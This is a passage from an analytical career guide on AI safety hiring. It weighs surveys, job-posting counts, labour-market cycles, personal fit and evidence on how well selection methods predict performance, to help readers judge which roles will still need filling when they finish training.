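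#### Operations and management

The evidence of a shortage is strongest for senior operations and management staff. The 80,000 Hours career guide cites two surveys, one by 80,000 Hours and one by an unnamed grantmaker. In both, organizations had the most trouble filling posts such as chief operating officer, chief of staff and senior programme manager. Few applicants combine management experience with knowledge of AI safety and good strategic judgement.

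Employers often reject experienced managers early for lacking this knowledge, which people in the field call context. 80,000 Hours explains that senior staff have to make decisions on their leaders' behalf. A team that thinks humanity could go extinct within ten years will budget differently from an ordinary charity, and a chief operating officer who doesn't understand why will make poor choices. Context matters less for a narrower job, such as setting up an IT system.

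Employers disagree about how long it takes to learn enough about AI safety to work in it. Linnik and Ismaili's *AI safety is maturing* (2026) draws on seven interviews, two of them with the same person, and one written response. Several participants thought a competent senior professional could learn enough in weeks. One organization had hired someone with no AI safety experience to work with outside institutions, and that person was soon very effective. A commenter who had run a regional AI safety group doubted that people could learn this quickly without a lot of individual mentoring. Participants also disagreed about research managers, and some thought a good project manager without a research background would struggle in that role.

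One participant, from a small, established research organization, said that hiring operations staff was not one of its main problems. It had filled its last operations job through a referral. Because the group was so small, even one such answer is a reason to doubt that every organization has the shortage. Linnik and Ismaili also warned that they were more likely to see a gap because they were both trying to move into these jobs themselves.

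Junior people may be able to fill some of these jobs eventually. In April 2026, the field-building organizations Kairos and Constellation argued in *AI safety's biggest talent gap isn't researchers* that ambitious junior people could learn to be programme managers or chiefs of staff but had no good way to start. They announced a training residency in the same post. According to 80,000 Hours, many organizations already promote junior staff because they can't find senior outsiders who understand their work. One expert would accept several fewer years of management experience in a candidate who could stand in for the organization's leaders on strategy.

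#### Grantmaking

*Talent Constraints in AI Safety* cites an estimate that only 30 to 60 people worldwide make grants in AI safety, and that they distribute hundreds of millions of dollars a year. Grantmakers say they miss promising projects because they don't have time to consider them. But even doubling the number of grantmakers would create only 30 to 60 jobs. So a grantmaker may be very valuable to the field even though most people who want the job won't get it.

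The sources also disagree about how much experience grantmakers need. 80,000 Hours has described grantmaking as a job people often reach after becoming experts in a field. But Julian Hazell, a former grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, says it was his first full-time AI safety job after graduate school. His former colleague Jake Mendel says even junior grantmakers can help develop Coefficient Giving's technical strategy.

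Another grantmaker gave the reviewer three reasons for hiring young people. Senior people usually have other valuable work to do, and experienced outsiders don't always share the funder's goals. In policy, people learn less from experience than one might expect, because it is hard to tell which campaigns worked. That grantmaker had also started early, so may underrate experience.

#### Governance

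The governance specialists MATS interviewed said that many candidates with strong technical skills don't know how government works. They may not know which agencies exist or how Congress makes policy, and they can't learn most of this by reading. MATS recommended placing people in government offices and think tanks.

Respondents to 80,000 Hours' 2025 survey had a lower requirement, suggesting that one to three years of general policy experience is plenty. 80,000 Hours' examples of such experience include reading a lot, building relationships and contributing to public consultations, and someone could do much of that without ever working in government. An applicant with this kind of experience might satisfy some of the leaders surveyed but not the people MATS interviewed. Neither source settles the matter, because MATS held few interviews on governance and 80,000 Hours didn't say how many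 leaders gave this answer.

Governance jobs also have requirements that a skills ranking leaves out. According to the spring 2026 review, many of these jobs are in Washington or Brussels, and some require a particular citizenship, a security clearance or a law degree. This may be why employers find it hard to hire Europeans who know about AI safety. The reviewer was less certain about governance than about any other area, and the fullest public account she found was from 2023.

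### Whether employers want ten years' experience

The sentence about ten years, near the end of Barnes's newsletter, is his own summary of a narrower finding. Several respondents said that talented people, or people who had spent one to three years building a relevant skill, could learn enough about AI safety from a BlueDot course or a fellowship to get hired. They excluded jobs in technical AI research, which most of MATS's evidence is about. For a machine learning graduate with two years' experience, the newsletter is therefore not a rebuttal of MATS.

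The difference in roles can't be the whole explanation, because 80,000 Hours also reports a shortage of senior people outside research. The questions differed too. An employer can say how much experience is enough to get some job, or which jobs are hardest to fill. Suppose an organization has two assistant posts with 50 suitable applicants each, and a chief operating officer post with none. Its director can truthfully say both that two years' experience is enough for an assistant and that the organization is short of senior people. An applicant with two years' experience would be eligible for an assistant post, but would be competing with 49 other suitable applicants.

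"Senior" can also mean different things. BlueDot's hiring managers said the strong track record they wanted could come from years of work or from "a few impressive projects". They didn't expect many years in AI safety, since few people have them. In 2024, yams and colleagues wrote that even inexperienced Iterators could contribute a lot to a team with many experiments to run. Employers seem to care less about years of experience than about how much help a new person will need. Someone with three years' experience and a finished project may need less help than someone with fifteen years in another field. But MATS found that the people who need little supervision are typically experienced.

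The reports differ in tone partly because they had different audiences. 80,000 Hours wanted to encourage its more than 500,000 newsletter subscribers to apply, whereas MATS was advising organizations that design training programmes. 80,000 Hours' guide for experienced managers says that employers badly need senior people, but it also tells junior readers to be optimistic because organizations promote from within. Both messages can be true, but readers may notice only the one addressed to them.

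It's harder to tell whether the two groups of respondents held different views. MATS's interviewees included research leads, who may feel the burden of supervision more than executives do, but neither organization has published individual answers that would let a reader check.

The reports also leave out how often people with one to three years' experience get hired. "Several" of 38 respondents could mean three or ten, and MATS described its findings as impressions rather than counts. Job advertisements are the easiest other evidence for a job seeker to find.

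### Checking the interviews against vacancies

AIS Hiring Snapshot's *The entry-level cliff in AI safety hiring* (2026) collected 69 open roles from the hiring systems of eight AI safety organizations on 17 June 2026. It classed about four of them (6%) as open to early-career applicants. A job counted if its title included a word such as "intern" or "junior", or if its description asked for a minimum of two years' experience or less. About 32 other jobs (46%) had explicitly senior titles, such as director or chief of staff.

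That leaves about 33 jobs in neither group, most of them with titles that don't indicate seniority. If all of them accepted early-career applicants, the share open to beginners would be 54% instead of 6%. That is unlikely, but 6% is still best read as a minimum. Only 11 of the 69 roles listed a minimum number of years of experience, and the median was four. This small group supports Barnes's claim that people don't need ten years, but also suggests that one or two will often be too few.

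A count of the jobs open on one day over-represents jobs that are slow to fill. Suppose employers advertise one junior and one senior job every month, and take one month to fill the junior job but six months to fill the senior one. On a typical day, one junior job and six senior jobs will be open. The June count may therefore overstate the share of advertised jobs that are senior. It is better evidence that senior jobs stay open for a long time, as one would expect if they are hard to fill.

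Counting postings over a longer period avoids this problem. 80,000 Hours' *Understanding trends in our AI job postings* covers 2023 to early 2025. Most of the roles were for people with one to four or five to nine years' experience, and fewer were entry-level or senior. The average number of AI-related roles rose from 63 a month in 2023 to 105 in 2024, though part of the rise may be because 80,000 Hours got better at finding them.

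These results look very different from the June 2026 count, but the two used different definitions. For example, a chief of staff job requiring six years' experience is senior by title but mid-career by years of experience. The job board covers companies and governments as well as nonprofits, and the two counts are more than a year apart. In both counts, few jobs suited complete beginners. Anthropic's own vacancies, which AIS Hiring Snapshot counted separately, included a similarly small share for early-career applicants, though most of those jobs weren't in safety.

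#### Skills in job advertisements

Vacancies can also show needs that the interviews missed. In *What 3,654 job postings tell us about talent needs in AI* (2026), Weronika Zurek, who also wrote the spring 2026 review, analysed three years of postings from the 80,000 Hours job board, up to March 2026. Staff at 80,000 Hours had labelled each posting with the main skills it required.

| Type of posting | Postings | Most common skills |
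|---|---|---|
| AI companies | 645 | Information security 49%, software engineering 39%, research 37% |
| Nonprofits | 440 | Research 47%, policy 30%, outreach 21% |
| Public institutions | 386 | Policy 55%, research 48%, software engineering 24% |
| Leadership roles at all types of organization | 349 | Management 52%, operations 36%, policy 34% |

Information security is the clearest example. It appeared in nearly half of the AI companies' postings but fits none of the three MATS types, which describe researchers and those who support them. Someone who read only the 2024 MATS report could have concluded that these companies had little need for security engineers.

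The figures for leadership roles fit what employers told MATS about people skills. Only 9% of leadership postings had a research label. Zurek warned against overinterpreting this, since the labels cover only the most important skills and a director may still need to understand research.

A single large employer can also distort the figures for a category. The UK AI Security Institute posted 215 of the 386 jobs at public institutions. It wanted software engineers for a third of its jobs, while the other institutions wanted them for 12% of theirs. The combined figure would give someone hoping to write software for another government body too optimistic an impression.

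The counts show how many jobs employers advertise, but not how hard they are to fill. Research was the most common skill overall, in 43% of postings, and is also the skill most fellowships teach. An employer might find ten suitable researchers for one post and no suitable chief of staff for another, yet each post would count once. Interviews show this difference better, so a claim of shortage is most convincing when employers report it and their advertisements also stay open.

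### What advertised posts miss

Many jobs never appear on a job board. 80,000 Hours often hears from employers who want to hire people with decades of experience but may not advertise for them. Zurek also expected her data to underrepresent leadership and senior roles. Most participants in Linnik and Ismaili's study indicated that they usually found operations and similar staff through personal connections.

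The June 2026 count argues that its figures probably understate how hard it is for beginners to get in, because so much senior hiring is private. But some junior hiring is private too, since an organization may offer a job to someone finishing a fellowship without ever advertising it. Without knowing how many junior and senior jobs go unadvertised, nobody can tell whether the junior share of advertised jobs is higher or lower than the junior share of all jobs.

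80,000 Hours said in an August 2026 advert for jobs on its headhunting team that roughly half of the people eventually hired for the roles it searches for had never been in its database. Joining one database is therefore no substitute for applying directly or meeting people in the field, though the figure doesn't show how the employers found the people they hired.

Vacancy counts also miss work that an organization wants done but doesn't yet advertise because nobody has time to manage another researcher. Some advertisements only invite expressions of interest, and an employer may post the same job twice or hire several people through one advertisement.

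The results also depend on which jobs 80,000 Hours selects, since it lists only roles that it thinks could help reduce the largest risks from AI. Postings requiring policy skills increased after mid-2023, around the time 80,000 Hours moved AI governance to the top of its career rankings. Employers may have wanted more policy staff, or 80,000 Hours may have looked harder for policy jobs.

A job seeker can make a more useful count by following one type of role for a few months and noting the experience each advertisement requires and how long it stays up. Linnik did something similar in 2025. In about five weeks, he found 25 AI safety jobs on four job boards that matched his skills in running organizations. At that rate, there would be around 250 a year worldwide, before ruling any out because of location or the right to work in a country.

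### How well the evidence supports each claim

The spring 2026 review ends with a list of topics on which its author couldn't find enough information. She found almost nothing public about hiring at governance organizations or at foundations other than Coefficient Giving. She also found no good data on whether the field has enough leaders or whether programmes that help people start organizations can find good founders. Nor did she find forecasts of how hiring needs will change.

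She had been in the field for only four months when she wrote her review, and she warned that much of her information came from a few prolific sources, especially MATS and grantmakers at Coefficient Giving. A claim that appears in five articles may have started with one set of interviews, so the table below counts the two MATS reports as one source and does not count the review when it only repeats someone else's finding.

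| Type of role | Several sources support | One source supports | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical research | Employers want people who need little supervision (MATS, BlueDot) | Work with a trusted colleague is the strongest signal (MATS) | How many junior researchers get jobs each year |
| Research management | Managers are hard to find and limit growth (yams and colleagues, Anthropic's interpretability team) | One manager makes room for five to ten researchers (yams and colleagues) | Whether a manager from another field can learn enough in weeks |
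| Information security | None of the hiring reports covers it in detail | Nearly half of AI companies' postings on one job board require it (Zurek) | How hard these jobs are to fill |
| Senior operations | Experienced people who understand AI safety are scarce (80,000 Hours, Linnik and Ismaili) | Some organizations have no shortage (Linnik and Ismaili) | How many posts stay empty, and for how long |
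| Junior operations | Junior staff can grow into senior jobs (80,000 Hours, Kairos and Constellation) | Many organizations promote their own junior staff (80,000 Hours) | How many employers will train a beginner |
| Governance | Policy experience is valuable (80,000 Hours, MATS, BlueDot) | One to three years is enough (80,000 Hours) | What most governance organizations need now |
| Grantmaking | Current and former Coefficient Giving staff report too little capacity, but they share an employer | There are 30 to 60 AI safety grantmakers worldwide (Hazell) | What other foundations need, and how much experience matters |
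| Founders | Only anecdotes suggest a shortage | Small organizations rarely want a second person with big ideas (yams and colleagues) | Whether the field has too few founders or too little support for them |

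## Checking whether a reported need will last until you are ready

A talent-need survey records what employers needed when they answered it, but a reader who has to train first will apply later. To check whether a need is likely to last, the reader can add the survey's age to their training time and see whether the need has changed a lot over shorter periods before. If it has, the survey is weak evidence about which jobs will be open when they are ready.

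Suppose someone reads MATS's second report in December 2026 and then trains for 18 months. MATS held the interviews between October and December 2025, so the answers will be about 13 months old by then. The reader will finish training in June 2028, about 31 months after the interviews, and finding a job could easily take another six months. For someone who can already do the job, only the first 13 months matter.

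### Changes between 2016 and 2018

Demand for web developers fell quickly. According to 80,000 Hours, organizations had "significant demand" for web developers and engineers in 2016. In 2017, leaders picked web development eight times, always when describing their own organization's needs, and in 2018 it received six picks. Someone who started a one-year course after reading the 2016 answers would have finished when most of the demand had gone. The size of the drop is uncertain because 80,000 Hours changed its questions in 2017. It also warned that the demand could return just as quickly.

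Demand for operations staff rose almost as fast. The table adds leaders' picks for their own organizations to their picks for effective altruism as a whole.

| Skill | August 2017 | June 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Operations | 23 | 41 |
| Management | 33 | 37 |
| Generalist researchers | 33 | 33 |
| Government and policy experts | 29 | 30 |
| Machine learning and AI expertise | 23 | 30 |
| Movement building and public speaking | 22 | 13 |
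| Web development | 8 | 6 |
| Philosophers | 2 | 2 |

Operations rose from joint fifth of 19 skills in 2017 to first in 2018, although 80,000 Hours recalled its 2017 rank as near the middle. It had less competition in 2018 because the most popular option of 2017, a mixture of good judgement and wide knowledge, was no longer on the list and leaders had to choose among narrower ones. Leaders also made more picks, 361 against 312, so operations would have risen to about 27 picks just by keeping its share. The other 14 picks are a real change in the answers, although 80,000 Hours' own articles about operations may have prompted some of them.

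80,000 Hours concluded from the 2018 results that the main needs were stable and building skills in those areas could be valuable in the long run. The figures for management, generalist research and policy do look stable. But the need for operations, which was also on its list of main needs, nearly doubled in ten months, so it wasn't stable, even if the change helps people who are already training. Picks for movement building fell by about two-fifths. Because the two surveys were only ten months apart, they can't show that any need would last for 31 months.

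Later evidence covers a longer period for a few skills. Leadership scored highly in 2024, and AI safety employers were still short of managers and senior operations staff in 2026. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* cites a 2023 survey in which respondents often said they needed information security experts, and nearly half of AI companies' postings up to March 2026 required information security skills. Demand for philosophers has also stayed low. These comparisons are rough because each survey asked different people, but they are better evidence than two surveys taken ten months apart.

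Some needs also end sooner because one hire can meet them. In 2017, 80,000 Hours explained that certain skills had scored low partly because organizations had recently hired people with them. A nonprofit with 15 staff may badly want a web developer until it finds one, and then not want another for years. Its need for managers, however, will probably grow as it hires. Before you train in a skill, it therefore helps to ask how many people with that skill one employer would hire.

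### AI and the demand for researchers

Past changes in demand are a poor guide to future demand when the work itself is changing. In both rounds of MATS's interviews, technical employers wanted Iterators, who run experiments on existing agendas, so demand for them lasted well over a year. But in the second round, most of the technical organizations expected Connectors, who create new agendas, to become more valuable within two years as AI did more of the everyday experimental work. That two-year period ends in late 2027, about six months before the reader in the example would finish training.

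The organizations also expected to need fewer people for junior technical work within two to five years. They expected to have more use for people who have research taste and strategic judgement, work well with others, or can direct AI systems. MATS found that senior engineers got much more out of AI tools than junior ones did. Beginners often accept badly designed AI code that an experienced engineer would catch, and somebody has to rewrite it later.

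In a comment under the report, MATS said that AI companies still wanted Iterators but admitted that AI would largely replace Iterators' skills within a few years. The companies were starting to look for people who combined the strengths of an Iterator and a Connector, or at least Iterators with exceptional research taste.

These are forecasts, and nobody has measured how well the employers forecast. The comment was a reply to a reader who worried that people might follow such advice and find that the jobs for Connectors and Amplifiers never appeared. MATS had not formally checked its 2024 findings either, and suggested looking again in two years.

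Even if the forecast about Connectors is right, organizations may not create many jobs for them. An organization whose founder already has a research agenda could use AI to run more of the founder's experiments without hiring a second person with big ideas. Demand for Connectors would grow more if AI made it cheaper for them to start their own organizations, but that growth would also depend on funders.

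Hiring at Anthropic suggests that demand for junior technical staff may fall sooner than MATS's interviewees expected. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, found that juniors made up a smaller share of the company's technical hires as its use of AI agents grew. Hiring managers increasingly looked for autonomy and judgement rather than technical expertise. According to NDTV's *Entry-Level Tech Hiring Is Slowing At Anthropic. Its Report Explains Why*, the junior share of technical hires had fallen from 27% to 9% since early 2025, and the junior share of technical employees from 21% to 14%. Advertisements for junior jobs had fallen especially sharply since December 2025, when MATS finished its interviews.

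Anthropic may still be hiring juniors even though their share of its technical employees fell from 21% to 14%. According to NDTV, the company had tripled in size in a year. If its technical departments also tripled, the number of junior technical employees would have doubled. In an April survey, only about a third of machine learning managers said they were hiring less because of AI. A company growing this fast may also want experienced people for reasons other than AI.

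Anthropic sells the product that it credits with these changes. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Report on AI and Hiring Draws Doubt* (2026) relays a *Guardian* story in which outside researchers questioned the study's motives and framing shortly before the company's expected stock market listing. The study also covers technical staff in general, most of whom don't work on safety. Still, its findings are consistent with the MATS interviews. Someone who can already run experiments well has good reason to apply now, while someone who won't be ready until 2028 should spend part of their training learning to choose experiments and to find mistakes in AI's work.

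### One hire now or two later

In 2018, 80,000 Hours asked leaders how urgently they needed staff. Each leader compared a good recent hire arriving when they did with two people of the same ability joining the community X years later. The leader's organization could hire both of the later people if it wanted them. Leaders chose the value of X that made the two options equally good, and the median of 24 answers was two years.

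80,000 Hours converted the answers into annual discount rates, which show how much less a hire is worth for each year of delay. If two people in two years are worth the same as one person today, then (1 + r)² = 2, so r is about 41% a year. The 10th percentile was 12% and the 90th was 169%. Three leaders answered six months, which implies a rate of 300%. The median rate for donations in the same survey was only 16%.

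At a rate of 41%, someone who trained for 18 months would have to become 68% more valuable just to make up for the delay. At 12%, they would need to become only 19% more valuable, and at 169%, more than four times as valuable. Whether the same course was worth taking could therefore depend on which leader's rate one used.

80,000 Hours had serious concerns about the results and strongly advised against making big career changes based on them. The question was confusing, and leaders had little time to think about it. A few said they had placed little value on the second person because their organization didn't need two people with the same skills, although that person could have worked elsewhere. This mistake makes the calculated rate too high. If a leader who answered "two years" thought the second person was only half as valuable as the first, the equation becomes (1 + r)² = 1.5, and the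 rate is about 22%.

Some of the impatience could be reasonable. A project might fail unless it finds someone immediately, or an early hire might help to recruit and train the next ones. 80,000 Hours also suggested that leaders may have expected each extra person with certain skills to add less than the one before. If so, a high rate would be a warning to anyone planning a long course, because the need would shrink as others arrived. But the answers don't show which of these reasons leaders had in mind.

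### When many people train for the same shortage

A shortage can end because people read about it and train to fill it. Each of them may be making a sensible decision, but if they all finish training at about the same time, there won't be enough jobs. *A Cobweb Model of the Supply and Starting Salary of New Engineers* (Freeman, 1976) applies this idea to engineering.

The National Academy of Engineering's *Understanding the Educational and Career Pathways of Engineers* (2018) illustrates the model with the founding of NASA in 1958, which increased demand for engineers. Universities couldn't produce more engineers for about four years, so employers competed for the existing ones and pay rose, which attracted students. When those students graduated, employers had more engineers to choose from and pay fell. Fewer students then chose engineering, which led to another, smaller shortage.

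In an invented example, a country has 100,000 engineers who earn $80,000 each. Demand then rises. For every extra $1,000 of pay, employers want 1,000 fewer engineers and 500 more people are willing to become engineers. Students consider only current pay when deciding whether to train.

| Time | Engineers | Pay |
|---|---|---|
| Before demand rises | 100,000 | $80,000 |
| Just after demand rises | 100,000 | $110,000 |
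| 4 years later | 115,000 | $95,000 |
| 8 years later | 107,500 | $102,500 |
| 12 years later | 111,250 | $98,750 |

The numbers eventually settle at 110,000 engineers earning $100,000. Students who enrolled because engineers were earning $110,000 graduate into jobs that pay $95,000. Students who enrolled four years later, when people were complaining of a glut, earn $7,500 more than they expected.

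80,000 Hours' *Why are wages less stable in skilled professions?* advises people choosing a career to average a profession's pay over past years instead of relying on its current pay. It cites a textbook by economist George Borjas, who finds strong evidence for such pay cycles in many professions. An average helps when pay rises and falls around a steady level, but it is too low when demand has risen permanently. In the example, the average from before the rise would be $80,000, while engineers eventually earn $100,000.

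#### Do students look ahead?

Ryoo and Rosen (2004), in *The Engineering Labor Market*, argued that students are less short-sighted than this. Their model, in which students partly anticipate future demand, fitted US data reasonably well. According to the National Academies' *Neglected Margins of Adjustment*, which discusses an earlier version of the work, they compared several assumptions about how students form expectations, including that students look only at current pay, and concluded that students look forward. When many people are already studying engineering, fewer new students enrol, which makes the swings smaller than in the simple cobweb model.

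The evidence doesn't completely settle the question. *Engineering undergraduate enrollment and the engineering labor market*, a thesis, used a model based on Freeman's approach that closely matched first-year enrolment trends from 1948 to 1986. Participants in the discussion reported by the National Academies doubted that Ryoo and Rosen's model would work as well for doctoral scientists. Doctoral training takes much longer, and the data may not show that demand has turned until years afterwards. Students may also overestimate their own ability and enter a field even when they know that typical pay will be low.

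AI safety has some of the conditions that can lead too many people to train for a field. A well-publicized shortage can attract trainees just as high pay does. Nonprofits often keep salaries fairly flat, so a surplus of trainees would lead to rejections rather than lower pay. Trainees also have trouble predicting how many openings there will be, because nobody has a reliable recent count of the jobs in the field.

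Other features of the field should make the swings smaller. The National Academy of Engineering notes that employers could recruit engineers from abroad within about a year, which made the cycles shorter and milder. AI safety employers can similarly hire people who already have most of the skills they need, such as software engineers from other companies. Many fellowships last only a few months, so organizers can change what they teach much faster than a university can.

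Ryoo and Rosen warned against subsidizing technical training ahead of demand unless the funders can predict the market better than the people in it. This concern also applies to AI safety fellowships. Donors may know more than applicants about future demand because they can talk to many employers, but an applicant can't assume that a funded place will lead to a job.

An applicant can ask a programme how many people finished its last two rounds and how many of them now have the kind of job it trains people for. Older figures are less useful. For example, MATS reports that 80% of people who took part before 2025 went on to work in AI safety, but they entered the job market before this year's 2,000 or more fellows.

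### Events of 2026 that changed demand

MATS's interviewees answered before the end of 2025, so their answers don't reflect the events of 2026 that affected demand for security staff, evaluators and grantmakers. Some of those events, however, created little work for outside applicants.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a push, begun in early April, to strengthen the company's defences. Anthropic believed that its new model, Mythos, was capable enough to become a target for well-resourced attackers, and that its use of AI agents had outgrown its monitoring. The company moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. These moves are strong evidence that it needed those skills, but much weaker evidence that it had jobs for newcomers. They were temporary, and by early summer most teams had met the conditions for returning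 to their previous work.

Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that in the autumn the company delayed training its next model by at least six weeks and was moving more than 100 additional employees, including some of its senior technical leaders, to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. Two large moves in one year suggest that the need for security skills may last, but both times Anthropic turned first to its own employees.

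AI could also change the security work itself. Anthropic said that it had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its systems, and that this was typical of what AI was uncovering across the industry. These discoveries create more work, but AI may also do a growing share of it. Someone starting an 18-month security course should therefore be more confident that security problems will still exist when they finish than that entry-level jobs will.

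Job advertisements are more direct evidence for outsiders. In July, Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic safety hiring targets nuclear and bio harm* that Anthropic was advertising for analysts to help stop people from using its models to build nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. These jobs were open to people outside the company but suit specialists. A few advertisements from one employer also don't show that demand will last until 2028.

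People who can test models, audit safety procedures or assess security may also be in greater demand. The news agency ANI reported in September that Anthropic had committed to embedding outside evaluators in the company, and that OpenAI had pledged to do the same. These voluntary promises may create only a few jobs, and the companies could withdraw them. According to Mathur, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has also proposed laws that would require independent testing, audits and embedded evaluators. Such laws would make the demand much more dependable, but a proposal doesn't justify starting a long course. A reader considering this work should check which audit laws have passed, when they take effect and who is allowed to do the audits.

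*Talent Constraints in AI Safety* argued that a stock market listing by Anthropic would probably bring far more funding into AI safety than the field could manage well, and that the field would need many more grantmakers. Anthropic had listed by the end of November, according to HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic* (2026). The listing makes the need more likely, but shareholders still have to decide whether to sell, how much to give and to whom, so it is unclear how many people foundations will hire. A would-be grantmaker can watch for new foundations and for existing ones that advertise several posts at once.

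## Weighing a survey against your own fit

Even if a shortage lasts, a particular reader may not be the right person to fill it. Someone who would make a poor grantmaker gains little from learning that foundations need grantmakers. The reader has to weigh how much more the world needs one role than another against how much better they would do in one than in the other, and both are uncertain.

### Three views on need and fit

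80,000 Hours' *Personal fit*, an older article, says fit is often the most important factor in choosing between career paths, but only after someone has found some promising ones. *How to get good at something useful*, part of the organization's career guide, treats fit as a multiplier. Someone half as good as the typical person at a job with twice the usual impact would achieve no more than a typical person in an ordinary job. The guide therefore advises people against taking any high-impact job they would do badly.

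*Personal fit is different from the thing that you already like*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, advises people to identify high-impact options first and only then ask which might suit them. A commenter replied that this is very hard for people who have cared about one cause for most of their adult lives, and that he would encourage them to do as much good as they can within that cause.

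Need should outweigh fit if options differ by very large factors. In the 2018 survey, leaders' median answers implied that the Long-Term Future Fund was 33 times as cost-effective as the global development fund. Three-quarters of them thought comparing the funds was a fairly good guide to the relative value of working on those causes. Few people would be 33 times better at one realistic job than at another, so a reader who accepts that figure should choose a cause before thinking about fit. But when 80,000 Hours asked people working on poverty and animal welfare the same question, their median answers for the two funds differed by a factor of only three.

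Those figures compare causes, and the surveys don't include similar figures for skills. Operations got 41 picks in 2018 and philosophers got two, but that doesn't mean one more operations manager is worth 20 more philosophers. 80,000 Hours wrote that a low-ranked skill can still be a great option for someone with high enough personal fit.

A third view is that a survey should only help a reader decide which options to test. According to Rethink Priorities, before the 2024 survey began, the EA Infrastructure Fund warned in its grant recommendation that readers might defer to the results without considering their own circumstances. Whether this view is right depends on how much people differ in how well they do the same job, and how early anyone can tell.

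### When a need justifies a worse fit

A talent need is sometimes a good reason to take a job that suits you less well. 80,000 Hours' *Should you play to your comparative advantage when choosing your career?* explains why, using an example of two invented people who could each work in research or outreach.

| Person | Good done in research | Good done in outreach |
|---|---|---|
| Carlie | 2 | 7 |
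| Dave | 1 | 4 |

If outreach has room for both Carlie and Dave, they should both work there, for a total of 11. If each field has room for only one person, Carlie should do outreach and Dave research, because that totals 8 and the reverse totals only 6. Dave then takes the job he is worse at, even though Carlie would do it better than he would. Research is his comparative advantage, the job where he does the most good once the two of them coordinate.

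But if Dave insists on outreach, Carlie adds nothing by joining him and should do research. Readers of a survey are in a similar position, because they don't know who else has read it or what those people will do. *Comparative advantage does not mean doing the thing you're best at*, another forum post, argues that situations like Carlie and Dave's are rare. Its author has found that the theory of comparative advantage misleads people more often than it helps. *Comparative advantage in the talent market* instead argues that people should be willing to work even on causes they don't find compelling if their comparative advantage lies there.

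The theory is easiest to apply when two people know each other. In the early days of 80,000 Hours, Benjamin Todd and a man called Matt each considered running the organization or earning to give. They judged that Todd would run it better and Matt could earn more, so Todd became chief executive. A survey reader can't make that comparison, because even a perfect survey of employers' needs would leave out how many other people have each skill and what else they could do. 80,000 Hours suggests starting with the job where you would do the most good if you ignored coordination, then adjusting that choice only as far as the evidence allows.

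Surveys can still correct the common mistake of comparing yourself with your friends. Someone whose friends are all excellent programmers may not realize that programming skill is scarce elsewhere.

### How much output differs between people

The argument for putting fit first relies on large differences in output between people. *How much does performance differ between people?*, by Daniel and Todd, reviews the research on this, and the table shows some of its figures for past output.

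| Output measured | 90th percentile, compared with the median | 99th percentile, compared with the median | Share produced by the top 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple jobs, such as mail carrier | 1.2 times | 1.4 times | 3.0% |
| Moderately complex jobs, such as cook | 1.4 times | 1.7 times | 3.7% |
| Papers by scientists with long careers | 2.1 times | 3.8 times | 4.0% |
| Citations to those scientists | 3.1 times | 7.5 times | 7.2% |
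| Founders' equity in companies funded by Y Combinator, counted by company | Not reported | Not reported | Over 80% |

Fit therefore matters much more in some kinds of work than in others. Daniel and Todd had no comparable figures for chiefs of staff or grantmakers, so readers have to guess which of the kinds of work they did cover those jobs resemble.

The often-repeated claim that people differ a hundredfold in productivity is weaker than it sounds. The career guide quotes a study which found that the most productive contributor in a field is usually about 100 times as prolific as the least productive, but an employer rarely has to choose between those two people. In the same study, the top 10% made about half of all contributions and the bottom 50% about 15%, so the average person in the top tenth produced about 17 times as much as the average person in the bottom half. Even that figure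 compares people across a whole field, including some who contribute very little, and it counts contributions without measuring their value.

Claims about programmers have a similar problem. Daniel and Todd say that some software engineers produce ten times as much as others, but they support this mainly by noting how common the claim is. One of their examples, a Netflix presentation, gives no source.

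Candidates on a shortlist may also differ considerably in how good they are. Daniel and Todd found that differences were often larger within highly selected groups, such as scientists who publish in *Nature*. They weren't sure how generally this holds.

### How much of the difference anyone can predict

80,000 Hours' *How much do people differ in productivity?* (2021) concludes that large differences in performance can be really important but are "often oversold". It compares them to a lottery, where results are very unequal but can't be predicted, so there is no reason to choose a ticket for its fit. For someone choosing a job, only the differences they can predict matter.

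The best evidence of predictable differences comes from science. Daniel and Todd rely on a 2016 study by Sinatra and colleagues, which modelled a paper's citations as the scientist's ability multiplied by luck. Luck mattered most for any single paper but largely averaged out over a career. A scientist at the 90th percentile of ability could expect 1.8 times as many citations per paper as the median scientist. Sinatra and colleagues could predict later citations reasonably well from a scientist's first 20 or 50 papers.

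Most people choosing a first job have published nothing. The main sample was also limited to 2,887 physicists who had kept publishing for at least 20 years, so it can't show whether a student would last that long. Another study used an earlier sign of ability and found that each extra point at the International Mathematical Olympiad was associated with 4.5% more citations later. A ten-point lead would therefore predict about 55% more citations, which is a useful difference but far smaller than a hundredfold one.

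After their review, Daniel and Todd were a little less confident that very large, predictable differences are widespread, but they still guessed that such differences are common in complex work whose results can reach many people. 80,000 Hours says in its summary of the review that moving from the 80th percentile to the 90th or 95th in such fields could make a person's expected output several times higher. However, in the review's figures for career citations, moving from the 80th percentile to the 90th raises output by only about 50%.

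#### Interviews and work samples

Employers have the same problem, and researchers have studied their hiring methods for a century. *Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) re-examined earlier reviews of how well those methods predict job performance. *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) compared the resulting estimates with the standard ones from 1998.

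A correlation of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means none. The last column, calculated from the 2022 figures, gives the chance that the higher scorer of two random applicants would also do the job better, if scores and performance follow a normal distribution.

| Method | 1998 correlation | 2022 correlation | Chance that the better scorer does better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interview, with set questions and ratings | 0.51 | 0.42 | 64% |
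| Test of job knowledge | 0.48 | 0.40 | 63% |
| Work sample | 0.54 | 0.33 | 61% |
| Test of general mental ability | 0.51 | 0.31 | 60% |
| Unstructured interview | 0.38 | 0.19 | 56% |
| Years of experience | 0.18 | 0.07 | 52% |

Most of the dispute about these figures is over how to account for applicants who were never hired. Researchers can measure performance only among employees, who usually differ less from one another than applicants do, so a useful test can look weak. Earlier reviewers raised their estimates to correct for this. Sackett and colleagues argued that the corrections were often far too large, because reviewers had taken them from studies of applicants and applied them to studies of existing staff.

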